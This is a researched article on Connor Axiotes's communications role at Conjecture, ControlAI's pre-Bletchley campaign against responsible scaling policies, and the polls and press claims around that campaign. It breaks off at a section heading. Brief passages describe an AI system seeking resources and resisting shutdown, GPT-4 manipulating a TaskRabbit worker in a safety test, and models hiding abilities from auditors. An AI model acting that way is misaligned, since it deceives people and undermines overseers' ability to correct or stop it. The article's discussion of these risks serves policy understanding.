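# Connor Axiotes's communications work at Conjecture and ControlAI, 2023–24

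## Who Connor Axiotes is and what is known of his role

Connor Axiotes is a British political communicator and documentary producer. In 2023 he was strategic communications lead at Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. He came to Conjecture from a free-market think tank, later worked for a British prime minister, and then turned to making a film about the risks of AI. He is easy to confuse with Connor Leahy, Conjecture's co-founder and its chief executive until 2026, who represented the company in public far more often.

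Axiotes worked at Conjecture during a busy period for AI policy. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI (the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models). In the weeks before the summit, Conjecture helped launch ControlAI, a campaign group that aimed to influence what the governments would endorse.

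### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. *Tipping Point*, a think-tank paper by Axiotes and Bolland (2023), defines both as systems that, at a minimum, outperform people in every kind of task that people and the systems share. Its definition of AGI is therefore stricter than the usual one, because it requires superhuman performance.

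The glossary of the same paper explains why such systems might be dangerous. An AI system may have its own goals or goals its developers gave it. Whatever the goal, gaining resources and avoiding being switched off will help the system reach it, so a capable system has a reason to seek both. These intermediate or "instrumental" goals may conflict with what people want. It is hard to check for this conflict in advance because engineers do not fully understand the inner workings of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Axiotes and Bolland prefer the wider term "existential risk", which also covers a catastrophe that some people survive but humanity never recovers from.

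The terms "responsible scaling policy" and "moratorium" recur in the campaigns. Scaling is developers' term for training a model with more computing power, which they have found tends to make it more capable. A responsible scaling policy is a developer's voluntary plan to train or release stronger models only if they meet the developer's own conditions for safety tests and safeguards. A moratorium is an agreed halt to developing AI above a stated level of capability or computing power.

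### Conjecture and ControlAI

Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022, in a small shared office in London. The company grew out of EleutherAI, an online community that Leahy and Black had co-founded in 2020. EleutherAI's members built open-source language models and were early to discuss the dangers of such models. Two of their models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, were the largest open-source releases of their time, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*.

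The founders said their purpose was to solve the control problem, which is how to build a powerful AI system that reliably stays under human direction. They compare this to the approach of the Wright brothers, who worked first on a glider that would fail without killing the pilot and treated the engine as the easier part. In this comparison, a language model is only an engine. The aircraft is Conjecture's proposed design, Cognitive Emulation, a way of building systems on top of language models so that people can audit and control them. The company trains its own models and looks for business customers, so it has always been a developer with a product to sell as well as a critic of how others develop AI.

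ControlAI is a campaign group that says it was formed in October 2023, in the run-up to the Bletchley summit. Its leader, Andrea Miotti, also worked at Conjecture. ControlAI says its first campaign aimed to stop governments from endorsing responsible scaling policies, which it saw as permission for the large AI companies to keep scaling without real limits. From December 2023 to June 2024 it campaigned against deepfakes, which are realistic fake video, images or audio of real people, made with AI. Since March 2025 its main programme has been the Direct Institutional Plan, which opposes the development of superintelligence.

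The two organisations have overlapping leaders and related aims. Besides Miotti, the overlap includes Leahy, who was Conjecture's chief executive until 2026, according to the Modern CTO Podcast. ControlAI's staff profile *Connor Leahy* now lists him as the group's US executive director. Both organisations are concerned with human control of AI: Conjecture looks for a way to build AI that people can control, and ControlAI wants governments to restrain companies from building it without such control. Leahy moved more than two years after the summit, so his move is better evidence of lasting ties than of how the two groups divided their work in 2023. The overlap among leaders also does not mean that every Conjecture employee worked for ControlAI, which is an important distinction in Axiotes's case.

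### Career

Axiotes worked in politics before he worked on AI. On an old profile at Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, he wrote that he had been on "the UK Prime Minister's campaign team" and had served as senior communications officer for a transport minister. According to the author note in *Tipping Point*, he worked for a member of Parliament before he joined the think tank, and a biography he published in 2025 says he advised a cabinet minister. Since British ministers usually sit in Parliament and some rise to the cabinet, these could be descriptions of one, two or three jobs. He names no minister in any of them.

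His next employer was the Adam Smith Institute, a London think tank that calls itself free-market and neoliberal. Its press releases listed another staff member as the media contact until at least the end of November 2022. Later releases list Axiotes, including those for reports on medium-sized businesses and the global minimum corporate tax. The institute calls him its Director of Communications and records a comment he gave the *Telegraph* on Britain's economic decline and a TalkTV interview about inflation and tax. On Manifund he gave himself a second title at the institute, Lead on Resilience and Risk, which sounds closer to the subject he took up next.

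Axiotes also commented on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do the most good and has long been interested in AI risk. In one comment he welcomed Andrew Mitchell as the new development minister, a post Mitchell took up in October 2022. In an undated comment he said he worked "in Politics and Economic Policy" in London and asked whom he should meet in San Francisco. In another he wrote that there was plenty of good but dense technical material about AI, and that frightening the public about it would take something more vivid. That interest in public messaging fits fairly well with both of his later jobs in the field.

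By the autumn of 2023 Axiotes had moved to Conjecture. On 27 September, five weeks before the summit, he and Bolland published *Tipping Point* through the Adam Smith Institute. The paper argues for more British investment in AI and for monitoring the largest models. It describes Axiotes as the institute's former Director of Communications and as "the Strategic Communications lead at Conjecture AI", so he must have changed jobs between the end of 2022 and that September.

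Axiotes was back in politics in 2024. In a fundraising post on the discussion site LessWrong, Axiotes (2025) wrote that he had worked on a prime ministerial campaign and on a general election in "the then Prime Minister's operations team". He captioned a picture in the post as showing him working for the prime minister in a media capacity in 2024. Britain held a general election that July, and Keir Starmer was in office when Axiotes wrote, so the "then" prime minister was almost certainly Rishi Sunak. The prime ministerial campaign is harder to date, because his old Manifund profile, written while he was still at the think tank, already mentions one.

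Axiotes was also at Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, at some point. He mentioned this in November 2026, when he thanked a supporter on Manifund and recalled their conversations about his film "when we were at Apart Research". He gave no title or dates, but work on the film began in March 2024, so the two men's time there probably overlapped with its early stages.

The film is *Making God*, a feature-length documentary about the race to build AGI, for viewers who may know of no AI beyond ChatGPT. Axiotes is executive producer and conducts interviews; Mike Narouei, formerly creative director at ControlAI, directs. When they appealed for £226,500 in April 2025, Axiotes argued that public opinion was the remaining option, because technical safety work might not succeed in time and international cooperation seemed to be breaking down. He argued that a film on a large streaming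 service could reach people who had never heard of the risks, and that some of them might then write to a legislator or join a protest, much as *Blackfish* and *An Inconvenient Truth* had stirred their audiences.

By 13 March 2026 Axiotes had reported that about $1.6 million had been raised or secured in gifts, co-production finance and funding commitments. He had also reported a partnership with the British documentary company Insight Film. In July he announced that the film had all the money it needed. In late November he wrote that it was in its final stages and that he and his colleagues had submitted it to several of the major 2027 festivals. He said they would finish it early in 2027, slightly later than the end-of-2026 date he had given in the summer. He declined to estimate how likely a major streaming service was to buy it.

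### The evidence for his work at Conjecture

The author note in *Tipping Point* is the best evidence for Axiotes's position at Conjecture. He very likely wrote it himself, as authors of such papers usually do, and his former employer, not Conjecture, published the paper. Even so, there is no good reason to doubt the job title it gives, because the note appeared publicly under his name while he held the job, when a false title would have been easy to notice and awkward to explain. The note also calls Conjecture the largest AI safety company in the UK, but that is an employee's description of his own firm.

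The note does not give his duties or the dates he started and left. His previous job, at the Adam Smith Institute, is better documented. The institute's releases list him as a press contact and show that he commented on a chancellor's speech and went on television. The evidence for his work at Conjecture is mostly his job title, which implies responsibility for the company's public message, and his own later summary.

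In his 2025 fundraising post, Axiotes claims to have "produced viral engagement with millions of impressions on X at Conjecture and the ASI" (the Adam Smith Institute). An impression is one showing of a post on someone's screen, even if they scroll past, so one person can account for several. The claim is plausible, since a communications professional could get millions of impressions from a few successful posts, but it is hard to use because he combines two employers in one figure and identifies no posts. He does not say whether the posts came from his own account or an organisation's, or how much of the total concerned AI, and his work for the think tank dealt largely with tax, housing and growth. He was also writing to persuade donors, who would want to hear about reach.

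The much larger audience figures in that post, including the total of more than 60 million views over nine months, are for films Narouei directed at ControlAI, some of them about deepfakes. Axiotes does not claim credit for ControlAI's videos, but a reader could easily attribute them to him because the two biographies appear one above the other and the men have since been partners in a film company.

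It is unclear whether he had any part in ControlAI. The only firmly dated record of his post at Conjecture is an author note from 27 September 2023, which could hardly have mentioned ControlAI because the group formed the following month. The 2025 biography doesn't mention ControlAI either, although a credit there would have helped an appeal for money to make a film about AI risk, particularly beside Narouei's. This omission is only weak evidence against a formal post, because the biography is plainly a selection of highlights and also leaves out his title at Conjecture and his time at Apart Research.

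Axiotes was Conjecture's strategic communications lead in September 2023, but the dates he started and left the role are uncertain. Neither the author note nor his biography mentions a position at ControlAI or links him to a particular advert, opinion poll or news story from the campaigns. He may have contributed informally to some of them as a colleague of people who moved between the two groups, but that is a guess based on his job title and those connections.

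## What Axiotes argued in his own name

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Axiotes published seven posts on AI policy in his Substack newsletter, *Rules of the Game*, and co-wrote the paper *Tipping Point*. In these he favoured both outside scrutiny of the most powerful AI models and policies to help Britain build and use more AI. *Tipping Point* does not recommend a moratorium, and no title or subtitle in the newsletter calls for one.

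### Early comments and posts

Axiotes first wrote about AI as one danger among several. A footnote in *Tipping Point* credits him with *Why Existential Risks are really really bad*, a 2023 Adam Smith Institute blog post that lists climate disaster, nuclear war, pathogens and AI as existential risks. Axiotes cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, and asks whether readers would take a car journey with the same odds of death. He blames Britain's lack of preparation partly on short-term politics, since spending on remote dangers wins few votes at the next election. He proposes a government chief risk officer and clearer responsibility for risks across departments.

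His comments on the Effective Altruism Forum were more about persuasion. In the comment about frightening the public, he asked for more "Holy Shit Imagine an AI That Does This!!" content, but gave no evidence that vivid material changes minds. He probably wrote it in late 2022 or early 2023, before his time at Conjecture, because it falls in his comment history between a comment welcoming Andrew Mitchell's appointment and one asking about a first trip to San Francisco.

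In a later undated comment, he argued that AI companies needed direct relationships with legislators and their closest advisers. If AI development became frightening, he wrote, companies that already had those relationships would be better placed to ask a government for safety measures. He thought OpenAI was arguably the best connected, and asked whether it was the right company to shape safety policy or whether a more varied group, "perhaps more interested in the safety side", should do so. He did not name Conjecture, but it would have fitted that description.

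In newsletter posts from the first half of 2023, Axiotes introduced several ideas that he developed in the paper. On 30 March he published "Unaligned AI: a nuclear blast without the shell". Its subtitle presents AI safety work as the only way to reach a world of abundance, and adds that Elon Musk "might be (somewhat) right". Musk had just signed an open letter asking developers to pause training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. If Axiotes meant that letter, this is the closest his headlines come to supporting a pause, although "(somewhat)" indicates that he did not fully agree.

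In "What if *this* time it's different?", from 4 May, Axiotes suggested that superhuman AI might price people out of work, unlike earlier technologies, which created new work to replace the old. Economists often cite that history to answer fears about automation. He also suggested that a basic income could help those who lost their jobs. On 1 June, in "A(Eye)", he called third-party auditing "a good start" to tracking potentially harmful systems.

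These three posts may all predate his move to Conjecture. The only newsletter post certainly from his time there is "On the Edge of Superintelligence", which he published on 29 September to announce the paper.

### Monitoring and audits in *Tipping Point*

Axiotes and Bolland consulted some of their sources in June 2023 and cited a government report from September, so Axiotes may have begun the paper at the think tank and finished it at Conjecture. Bolland had been a research assistant at the institute and was starting an undergraduate degree at Oxford. The paper is good evidence of what Axiotes was willing to sign, but he and Bolland wrote it together, so any given passage could be Bolland's.

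The title refers to the point at which a useful ability becomes dangerous. For example, AI that designs vaccines on demand might also help someone design a biological weapon. The paper says, without citing a source, that close to 99 per cent of AI models do no harm, and calls for strict controls only on the few that might. Its authors feared that the European Union's AI Act would stifle innovation, citing an estimate that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20 per cent.

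Their main safety proposal is a system for monitoring the largest training runs, the long computations that produce a model. It adapts a reporting scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Before training, a developer would report how much computing power it planned to use and what it expected the model to be able to do. During training, it would report any large change in computing power and any alarming test result. Before release, it would report again, with a full set of capability tests, and it would keep testing after release in case new dangers appeared. Axiotes and Bolland suggest that the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new government research team, could run the system. They also want a register of incidents in which AI causes or threatens harm.

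Axiotes and Bolland would make outside audits mandatory for the largest or riskiest training runs. They cite ARC Evals, an independent group that tested GPT-4 before its release and prompted it to manipulate a person into doing a task for it through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring casual help. The group had worked with an older version of the model and without all the data it needed, so Axiotes and Bolland say that auditors must have "complete and unfettered access" to a model and its training data. Such access is hard to reconcile with their promise that the monitoring would be unobtrusive, because developers guard this information closely.

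The recommendations also do not specify what would happen to a model that failed its audit. In the main text, the authors quote a researcher's idea that high-risk training runs "would require the advance approval" of the monitoring body, which could then stop a particular run by refusing permission. This is the closest the paper comes to calling for a halt, but it describes a licence rather than a moratorium, since a developer that satisfied the regulator could carry on.

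Axiotes and Bolland also draw on ARC Evals' view that regular testing would warn developers in advance, so that they would "know to stop scaling up models further". The responsible scaling policies that ControlAI opposed rest on similar reasoning but are voluntary, whereas Axiotes and Bolland wanted the law to require audits.

### Regulatory markets

The paper's most distinctive proposal is to have private organisations write the detailed rules in a regulatory market, where they compete to regulate an industry under government supervision. Axiotes and Bolland take the idea from a 2020 paper by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, and argue that governments write rules too slowly for AI and lack the necessary expertise. They also argue that no developer wants to slow down alone for safety, because each wants to move faster than its rivals.

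They describe four steps:

1. The government defines the results it wants and sets technical standards for safe and transparent systems.
2. Private organisations compete to design rules and methods of oversight that would achieve those results.
3. The government accredits the most effective of them through a competitive process.
4. The government supervises the accredited regulators to make sure they serve the public interest and achieve the results.

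Suppose the government decided that no public chatbot should give useful help in making a dangerous pathogen. One private regulator might test each model with a team of biologists, while another might build an automated test and inspect the developer's safeguards. Ministers would judge both by whether the chatbots withheld that help, and could leave the choice of test to the regulators. A regulator that found a cheaper or more reliable method could win more business, so the authors expect competition to improve regulation.

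Competition could also weaken it. If developers chose and paid their own regulators, they would have a reason to prefer lenient ones. The paper does not specify who would choose or pay them. It proposes government accreditation and supervision as protection against lenient regulators, but officials would need considerable expertise to tell a good regulator from a lenient one, and lack of expertise was the problem the market was meant to solve. Results are also hard to judge when the harm is a rare catastrophe. A private regulator might have a spotless record for years simply because no model had yet been capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

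### An international agency and nuclear weapons

Axiotes and Bolland wanted Britain to lead the creation of an International Agency for Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would run a monitoring and audit system for member countries and have the power to enforce it. It would also set safety standards, give technical advice, support research and prepare for emergencies. They wanted Britain to approach "strategic foes" as well as allies, arguing that nuclear verification would have failed without Russia.

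The agency could enforce its rules only in countries that had signed up. The paper elsewhere quotes a warning that "even a single non-compliant country could pose severe problems", but offers no way to deal with a country that stayed out. It does acknowledge that inspectors would need tools that did not yet exist. It calls for early work on ways to check how countries use AI hardware without exposing secrets, so that a partial system would be ready to expand once governments had the political will.

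Axiotes and Bolland also made a narrower proposal, that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) jointly promise to "air-gap" their nuclear weapons facilities from AI, or keep the two physically separate. To show the danger of automation, they recount how a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm because a real first strike would have involved many more. Investigators later traced the error to sunlight on high clouds.

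There was a precedent for a joint statement: in January 2022 the five countries had declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". A statement would have been easier to agree on than a treaty, but also easier to ignore because no inspectors would check compliance.

### Computing power, tax and income trials

Much of the paper is about helping AI grow. Its largest spending proposal is a British Compute Reserve, through which the government would buy cloud computing in bulk on long contracts and resell it at a discount. The reserve would cost £1 billion over five years and could grow to £10 billion. Safety research would be among the priority uses, and non-profit safety groups would receive the largest subsidies. The paper argues that private companies have priced universities out of advanced research, and estimates Britain's entire public stock of specialised chips for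 training AI models at about 1,000.

They also wanted a corporation tax rate below the current 25 per cent, citing Ireland's 12.5 per cent, as well as easier visas and more housebuilding to attract researchers. These are familiar free-market positions, and little in the argument for lower tax is specific to AI. They were more cautious about a state-built language model, which they thought might worsen an international race. If the government built one anyway, they wanted academics and private AI safety firms to have access to it. Axiotes's employer, Conjecture, was one such firm, and the paper names it among Britain's "brilliant" AI companies, so it stood to gain from some of his recommendations.

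For workers, the paper returns to the argument of Axiotes's May post. He and Bolland proposed a government study and trials of two kinds of payment. A universal basic income gives everyone the same sum. A negative income tax pays people who earn less than a set amount, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. They wanted large local trials of the negative income tax and a smaller one of basic income, since the only British trial they knew of would have 30 recipients. They suggested considering a negative income tax if unemployment reached about 10 per cent, a figure they admitted was arbitrary.

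### The paper and a ban

In October 2023, about a month after the paper appeared, ControlAI called for a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Axiotes and Bolland also thought that a superintelligence might destroy civilisation, but they wanted Britain to help bring about a safe one, and wrote that the country could "have our cake and eat it". A ban would rule that out, at least while it lasted.

The best argument for their approach is that governments can start on it now and will need it under almost any later policy. Officials cannot enforce a ban on the largest models if they do not know which companies are training them. Benjamin Todd argues in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that a pause will not be practical until there are ways to verify that everyone is observing it, and that it would have to include China. Monitoring and inspection would help verify compliance. In the meantime, people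 would keep the benefits of safer AI, including new medicines and faster growth.

The argument for a ban is that monitoring may not give a usable warning. An audit can show that a model can deceive people, but a model that passes may be hiding an ability or a goal that the auditors don't know how to find. If a single failure could be fatal, it is safer to stop before anyone builds such a system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several possible futures and concludes that all carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe except one in which governments build an "off switch" for dangerous AI work and then halt it. A ban protects people only if every capable developer obeys it, so a guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, goes too far in calling prohibition a "sure-shot way" to keep humanity in control.

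The two approaches therefore rely on many of the same measures. Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that governments still have to build the ability to halt development. The approaches conflict over what should happen in the meantime. *Tipping Point* would have added computing power, skilled workers and investment, some of which would have gone to safety research while the rest sped up development in general. Someone who expected superintelligence within a few years would find that hard to accept. Combining the two is easier to defend if dangerous systems are further away, or if other countries would build them whatever Britain did.

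### Posts from early 2024

Axiotes wrote three newsletter posts after ControlAI called for a ban. In "How should the *Government* utlise AI?", from 19 January 2024, he asked whether the UK government's plans for using powerful AI were safe. On 6 February, in "UK Government decides on 'agile' AI regulation", he asked whether a light-touch system would make Britain more flexible or "stop us from effectively protecting ourselves". He was almost certainly responding to the government's announcement *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, which left AI to existing regulators such as Ofcom, the communications regulator, and asked them to publish their plans by 30 April. "OpenAI's Politics", from 24 February, covered the company's statements about elections, democracy and government-linked hackers' misuse of AI.

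Axiotes returned to politics at some point in 2024, so he may have written these posts either at Conjecture or after leaving. The February question suggests that he had become less comfortable with light regulation than he was in *Tipping Point*, where he and Bolland welcomed the government's earlier version of the policy as "sensible". But doubting whether regulation is strong enough doesn't amount to supporting a ban, and the other two posts are about how governments and companies use or misuse AI, not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

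He was still writing about regulation in May 2025, when he published "Sam Altman wants AI regulation no more" on the anniversary of a 2023 Senate hearing. At the hearing, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the government should license large models, set safety standards and require independent audits. Axiotes and Bolland had cited those proposals to support their own.

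## The campaign before the Bletchley summit

ControlAI's first campaign took place over a few weeks. YouGov polled the public for the group on 18 and 19 October 2023, the *Guardian* ran its interview with Leahy on 20 October, and the summit opened on 1 November. Miotti spoke for ControlAI and Leahy for Conjecture. No document shows what part, if any, Axiotes played in the campaign.

The campaign mainly targeted responsible scaling policies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the testing group ARC Evals had published proposals for such policies in September. The British government then put "responsible capabilities scaling" on the summit's list of discussion topics.

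### Responsible scaling policies

A developer with such a policy lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests its models for signs of them. If it finds any, it must add safeguards before training or releasing a stronger model. Anthropic's version sorts models into "AI Safety Levels", each with its own required safeguards. If the safeguards for a level aren't ready, the company is supposed to pause.

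Defenders of these policies argue that a company can adopt one immediately, while legislation takes years. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what a developer should do if a test shows danger. A published policy also gives outsiders a promise to hold the company to and legislators a draft of rules they could later make compulsory.

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) set out ControlAI's case against scaling policies. Their first objection concerns the burden of proof. Under a scaling policy, a company may carry on until auditors find clear evidence that a model is dangerous, whereas in other high-risk industries the company must first show that its plans are safe. Miotti and Wasil argue that if the danger is extinction, the evidence may come too late.

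They also object that nobody enforces the policies. Each company writes its own, decides how much risk to accept and faces no penalty for breaking its commitments. It may even set the policy aside if, in its own judgement, a less careful competitor poses an unacceptable risk. They quote the physicist Max Tegmark, who joked that the term came from "the same lobbying firm that coined 'clean coal'".

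Their remaining objections are technical. They argue that tests can find only the abilities that testers think to look for, and that users often discover new ones long after a model's release. They also say that the safeguards for the most capable systems don't exist. Anthropic had acknowledged that it didn't yet know what its fourth safety level would require.

The objection about enforcement is the hardest to answer, since the policies were voluntary. Miotti and Wasil are less fair when they write that a policy need not specify whether the company would pause, because Anthropic's policy did specify this.

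### The demands in *Taking control*

Miotti and Wasil finished their paper in the last days before the summit. They wanted governments to found a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which they compared to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. MAGIC would be closed and highly secure, and a moratorium would prohibit work on AGI anywhere else in the world. The consortium's researchers would study how to control very capable systems, and could build them once they and world leaders had compelling evidence that doing so was safe.

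MAGIC would also enforce a limit on the computing power used in training, which developers measure in floating point operations (FLOP), the individual sums a computer performs. The limit had two thresholds:

- Above a "moratorium threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, only MAGIC could train a model.
- Between that and a lower "danger threshold", a company could train a model if it convinced regulators that the extinction risk was acceptably low.
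- Below the danger threshold, MAGIC would not regulate development at all.

Miotti and Wasil wrote that 10^24 FLOP was about the computation used to train ChatGPT, and that the vast majority of AI development needed far less. It was a severe limit for the leading companies. On 30 October, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the American government, but set the reporting threshold a hundred times higher.

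For models between the thresholds, a company might have to show that it understood how its system reached conclusions, that the system could not deceive people on its own initiative, and that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. Miotti and Wasil concede that AI experts do not know how to prove a system safe in this way. Until someone learned how, the middle tier might have been almost as closed to developers as the top one.

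They also wanted a "kill switch", meaning the practical ability to stop a training run or withdraw a model quickly. Officials would test it in regular drills, for example by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

The timetable called for one major country to impose its own cap first, a second summit to consider a treaty within six months of Bletchley, and most of the major AI powers to sign within a year. Countries that refused could face sanctions and lose access to advanced chips. These penalties at least address the problem of countries staying out, which *Tipping Point* had left open. But a year is very little time for the United States and China to agree on limits to a technology that both consider strategically vital, let alone on how to verify compliance.

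### The press and the "one in four" figure

Most of the public probably encountered the campaign through newspapers. ControlAI's list of its press coverage begins with the *Guardian* interview, headlined with Leahy's warning that the summit risked achieving very little. On 21 October, the *Sun* reported that a "tech boss" saw a 25% chance that AI would destroy human civilisation. The *Daily Star* also gave odds of one in four, and by 23 October another headline stated as fact that AI "has a one in four chance of destroying us". Miotti appeared on GB News on 29 October and, in the *Daily Mail* the next day, urged leaders to resist the "siren calls of insatiable big tech".

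The figure came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a 2023 interview on *The Logan Bartlett Show*. As Miotti and Wasil correctly report, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10–25%. The headline writers quoted only the top of the range, and some described the catastrophe as everyone dying.

ControlAI went further in a later summary of its work, *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, writing that all the major AI labs had admitted that AGI had a 10–25% chance of wiping out humanity. That is wrong, because the estimate came from one executive, who was not speaking only of extinction. The heads of three leading companies had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it gave no probability. Sam Altman had said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us",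 also without giving a probability.

There is less evidence about the advertising. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group with a few billboards of its own in London, told supporters that ControlAI was "doing bigger campaigning" in the city. It did not describe the adverts or say how many there were.

### The YouGov polls

The campaign based its claim to speak for the public on the October poll. YouGov questioned 2,086 UK adults online and weighted the results to represent the adult population, according to ControlAI's *Poll Results*. ControlAI published the main findings on 25 October in *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), reporting that 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, 78% supported a global watchdog and 86% supported a ban on deepfakes.

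ControlAI's write-up contains several slips. It dates the 2016 referendum on EU membership to 2017. The 86% figure, according to a later passage, is support for a ban on deepfakes made without the subject's consent. The group also reports 60% support both for the treaty and for the view that public policy should prevent superhuman AI outright, and it does not give the wording of either question.

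In the write-up, 74% of respondents agreed that public policy should aim to prevent AI from "rapidly" acquiring superhuman abilities. Miotti and Wasil left out "rapidly" when they cited this result, which made support for a slower pace look like support for a ban.

The answers also seem inconsistent. Only 57% wanted to slow the growth of AI's capabilities, slightly fewer than supported a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI. Someone who wants the ban would normally want the slowdown too, so some people were probably responding to the phrasing. Majorities backed every regulation YouGov asked about, including 74% for making companies register large training runs, a term few of them can have known. ControlAI took this as proof of strong demand, but survey respondents also tend to agree with proposals that sound sensible.

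Other polls suggest the unease was real, though they are less clear about a ban. In December 2023 YouGov asked 2,082 British adults its own questions and found that 60% were uncomfortable with the idea of an AI more intelligent than the average person, while 26% were comfortable. In an American survey included in PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, 49% supported "an international treaty to ban any 'smarter-than-human' artificial intelligence" and 20% opposed it.

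ControlAI commissioned another British poll in January 2025. YouGov questioned 2,344 adults on 16 and 17 January, and 60% favoured prohibiting smarter-than-human AI (ControlAI, *2025 Poll Results*, 2025). Perrigo (2025) reported in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* that 87% would make developers prove their systems safe before release. Only 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation, compared with 12% in 2023. The 2023 poll had also found 60% support, though for an international treaty rather than for outlawing such AI. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the repeated 60% makes it unlikely that the first result was just a reaction to the headlines of October 2023.

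### The objection about present harms

ControlAI thought the summit would do too little about extinction, while many other campaigners objected that it would deal almost entirely with that risk. Two days before it opened, more than 100 civil society organisations called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak, PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit* reported. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, said that British public bodies were already using AI in ways that exposed people to error and bias on a massive scale. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the summit was largely about models and capabilities that did not yet exist.

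Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued that this "apocalyptic" focus echoed the interests of the AI industry and ignored people whom AI was already harming. He cited Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour labelling training data, and residents of Santiago, Chile, who were fighting a Google data centre that they expected to use 169 litres of water a second in an area with a severe drought.

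ControlAI answered in *Poll Results* that government regulation of the most advanced models would reduce the risk to human survival and also make deepfakes harder to produce. This argument is only partly convincing, because people can make deepfakes with small, freely available models that a cap on large training runs would not affect. Such a cap would also do nothing about biased decisions in public services or the pay of data workers.

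The charge of serving the industry doesn't fit ControlAI, because its demands would have stopped the largest developers from training their next models. ControlAI and the critics both complained that the companies had too much influence over the summit. The critics' complaint about the agenda and guest list was better founded, since frontier risks got most of the attention and civil society got few seats. But Birtwhistle also noted that the government had widened the agenda over the summer to include misinformation. ControlAI's next campaign was about deepfakes, a present harm.

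### What the summit agreed

Miotti and Wasil had written down in advance how they would judge the summit. An "adequate" summit would acknowledge that continued frontier development posed an extinction risk and agree in principle to limit scaling. An "excellent" one would agree on concrete limits. An "insufficient" one would endorse voluntary measures and leave companies to govern themselves.

The result was closest to "insufficient". In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI but did not mention extinction or agree to any limit on scaling. ControlAI criticised the omission of extinction at the time.

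The summit produced some measures beyond company promises. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several countries and the leading developers agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, would lead an international report on the evidence, and South Korea and France would host further summits.

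In discussion, several participants went further and suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Another suggestion was that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Miotti and Wasil wanted a similar rule, but one that applied before a model's training rather than before its release. The participants left both ideas for later summits.

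### ControlAI's claims of success

In its later summary, ControlAI said it had made AI a front-page topic among British journalists, reversed the endorsement of scaling policies to the point that Sunak refused to use the term when asked, and ensured that the summit's communiqué endorsed neither scaling nor scaling policies. It also counted Sunak's speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk among its achievements.

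The claim about the communiqué is true of the Declaration's wording, but the government did promote scaling policies. It had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and on 27 October it issued guidance whose first topic was "responsible capability scaling". Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published policies. At the summit, participants welcomed the guidance and pressed all frontier developers to develop and publish such policies further. A week later, the government told Parliament in a ministerial statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that it was pleased with the companies' response.

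Sunak may well have avoided the phrase, though ControlAI neither quotes him nor names the occasion. There was probably no endorsement to reverse, either. Just before the summit, Miotti and Wasil wrote only that a member of the government had "briefly mentioned" scaling policies as a possible measure.

ControlAI overstates what Sunak said in his speech on 26 October. He quoted the experts' statement on extinction and said that humanity might lose control of AI, but he called this an unlikely and extreme case, said that experts disagreed about it, and told people not to lose sleep over it. He did not mention extinction in his closing remarks at Bletchley. The campaign also probably didn't bring the subject to his attention, since the statement he quoted dated from May and the government had listed frontier risks first in the summit objectives it published on 4 September.

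ControlAI's published material does not show whether the campaign changed the communiqué. A draft from which officials had removed an endorsement would be good evidence, as would an official's account of changing course, but the group offers neither. A simpler explanation for the lack of an endorsement is that the Declaration needed the agreement of 28 countries, including China and the United States, and was never likely to endorse a particular type of company policy that was only weeks old.

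ControlAI's case for having made a difference is strongest on press coverage. It probably contributed to several newspapers using the "one in four" figure within a few days of each other, although a prime minister's summit with world leaders and Elon Musk would have made the news anyway.

A California act that took effect in January 2026 required the largest developers to publish safety plans of this kind and follow them. In Britain such plans were still voluntary, as was the model testing by the government's AI Security Institute that a RUSI guest commentary describes.

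## The campaigns after the summit and the change of method

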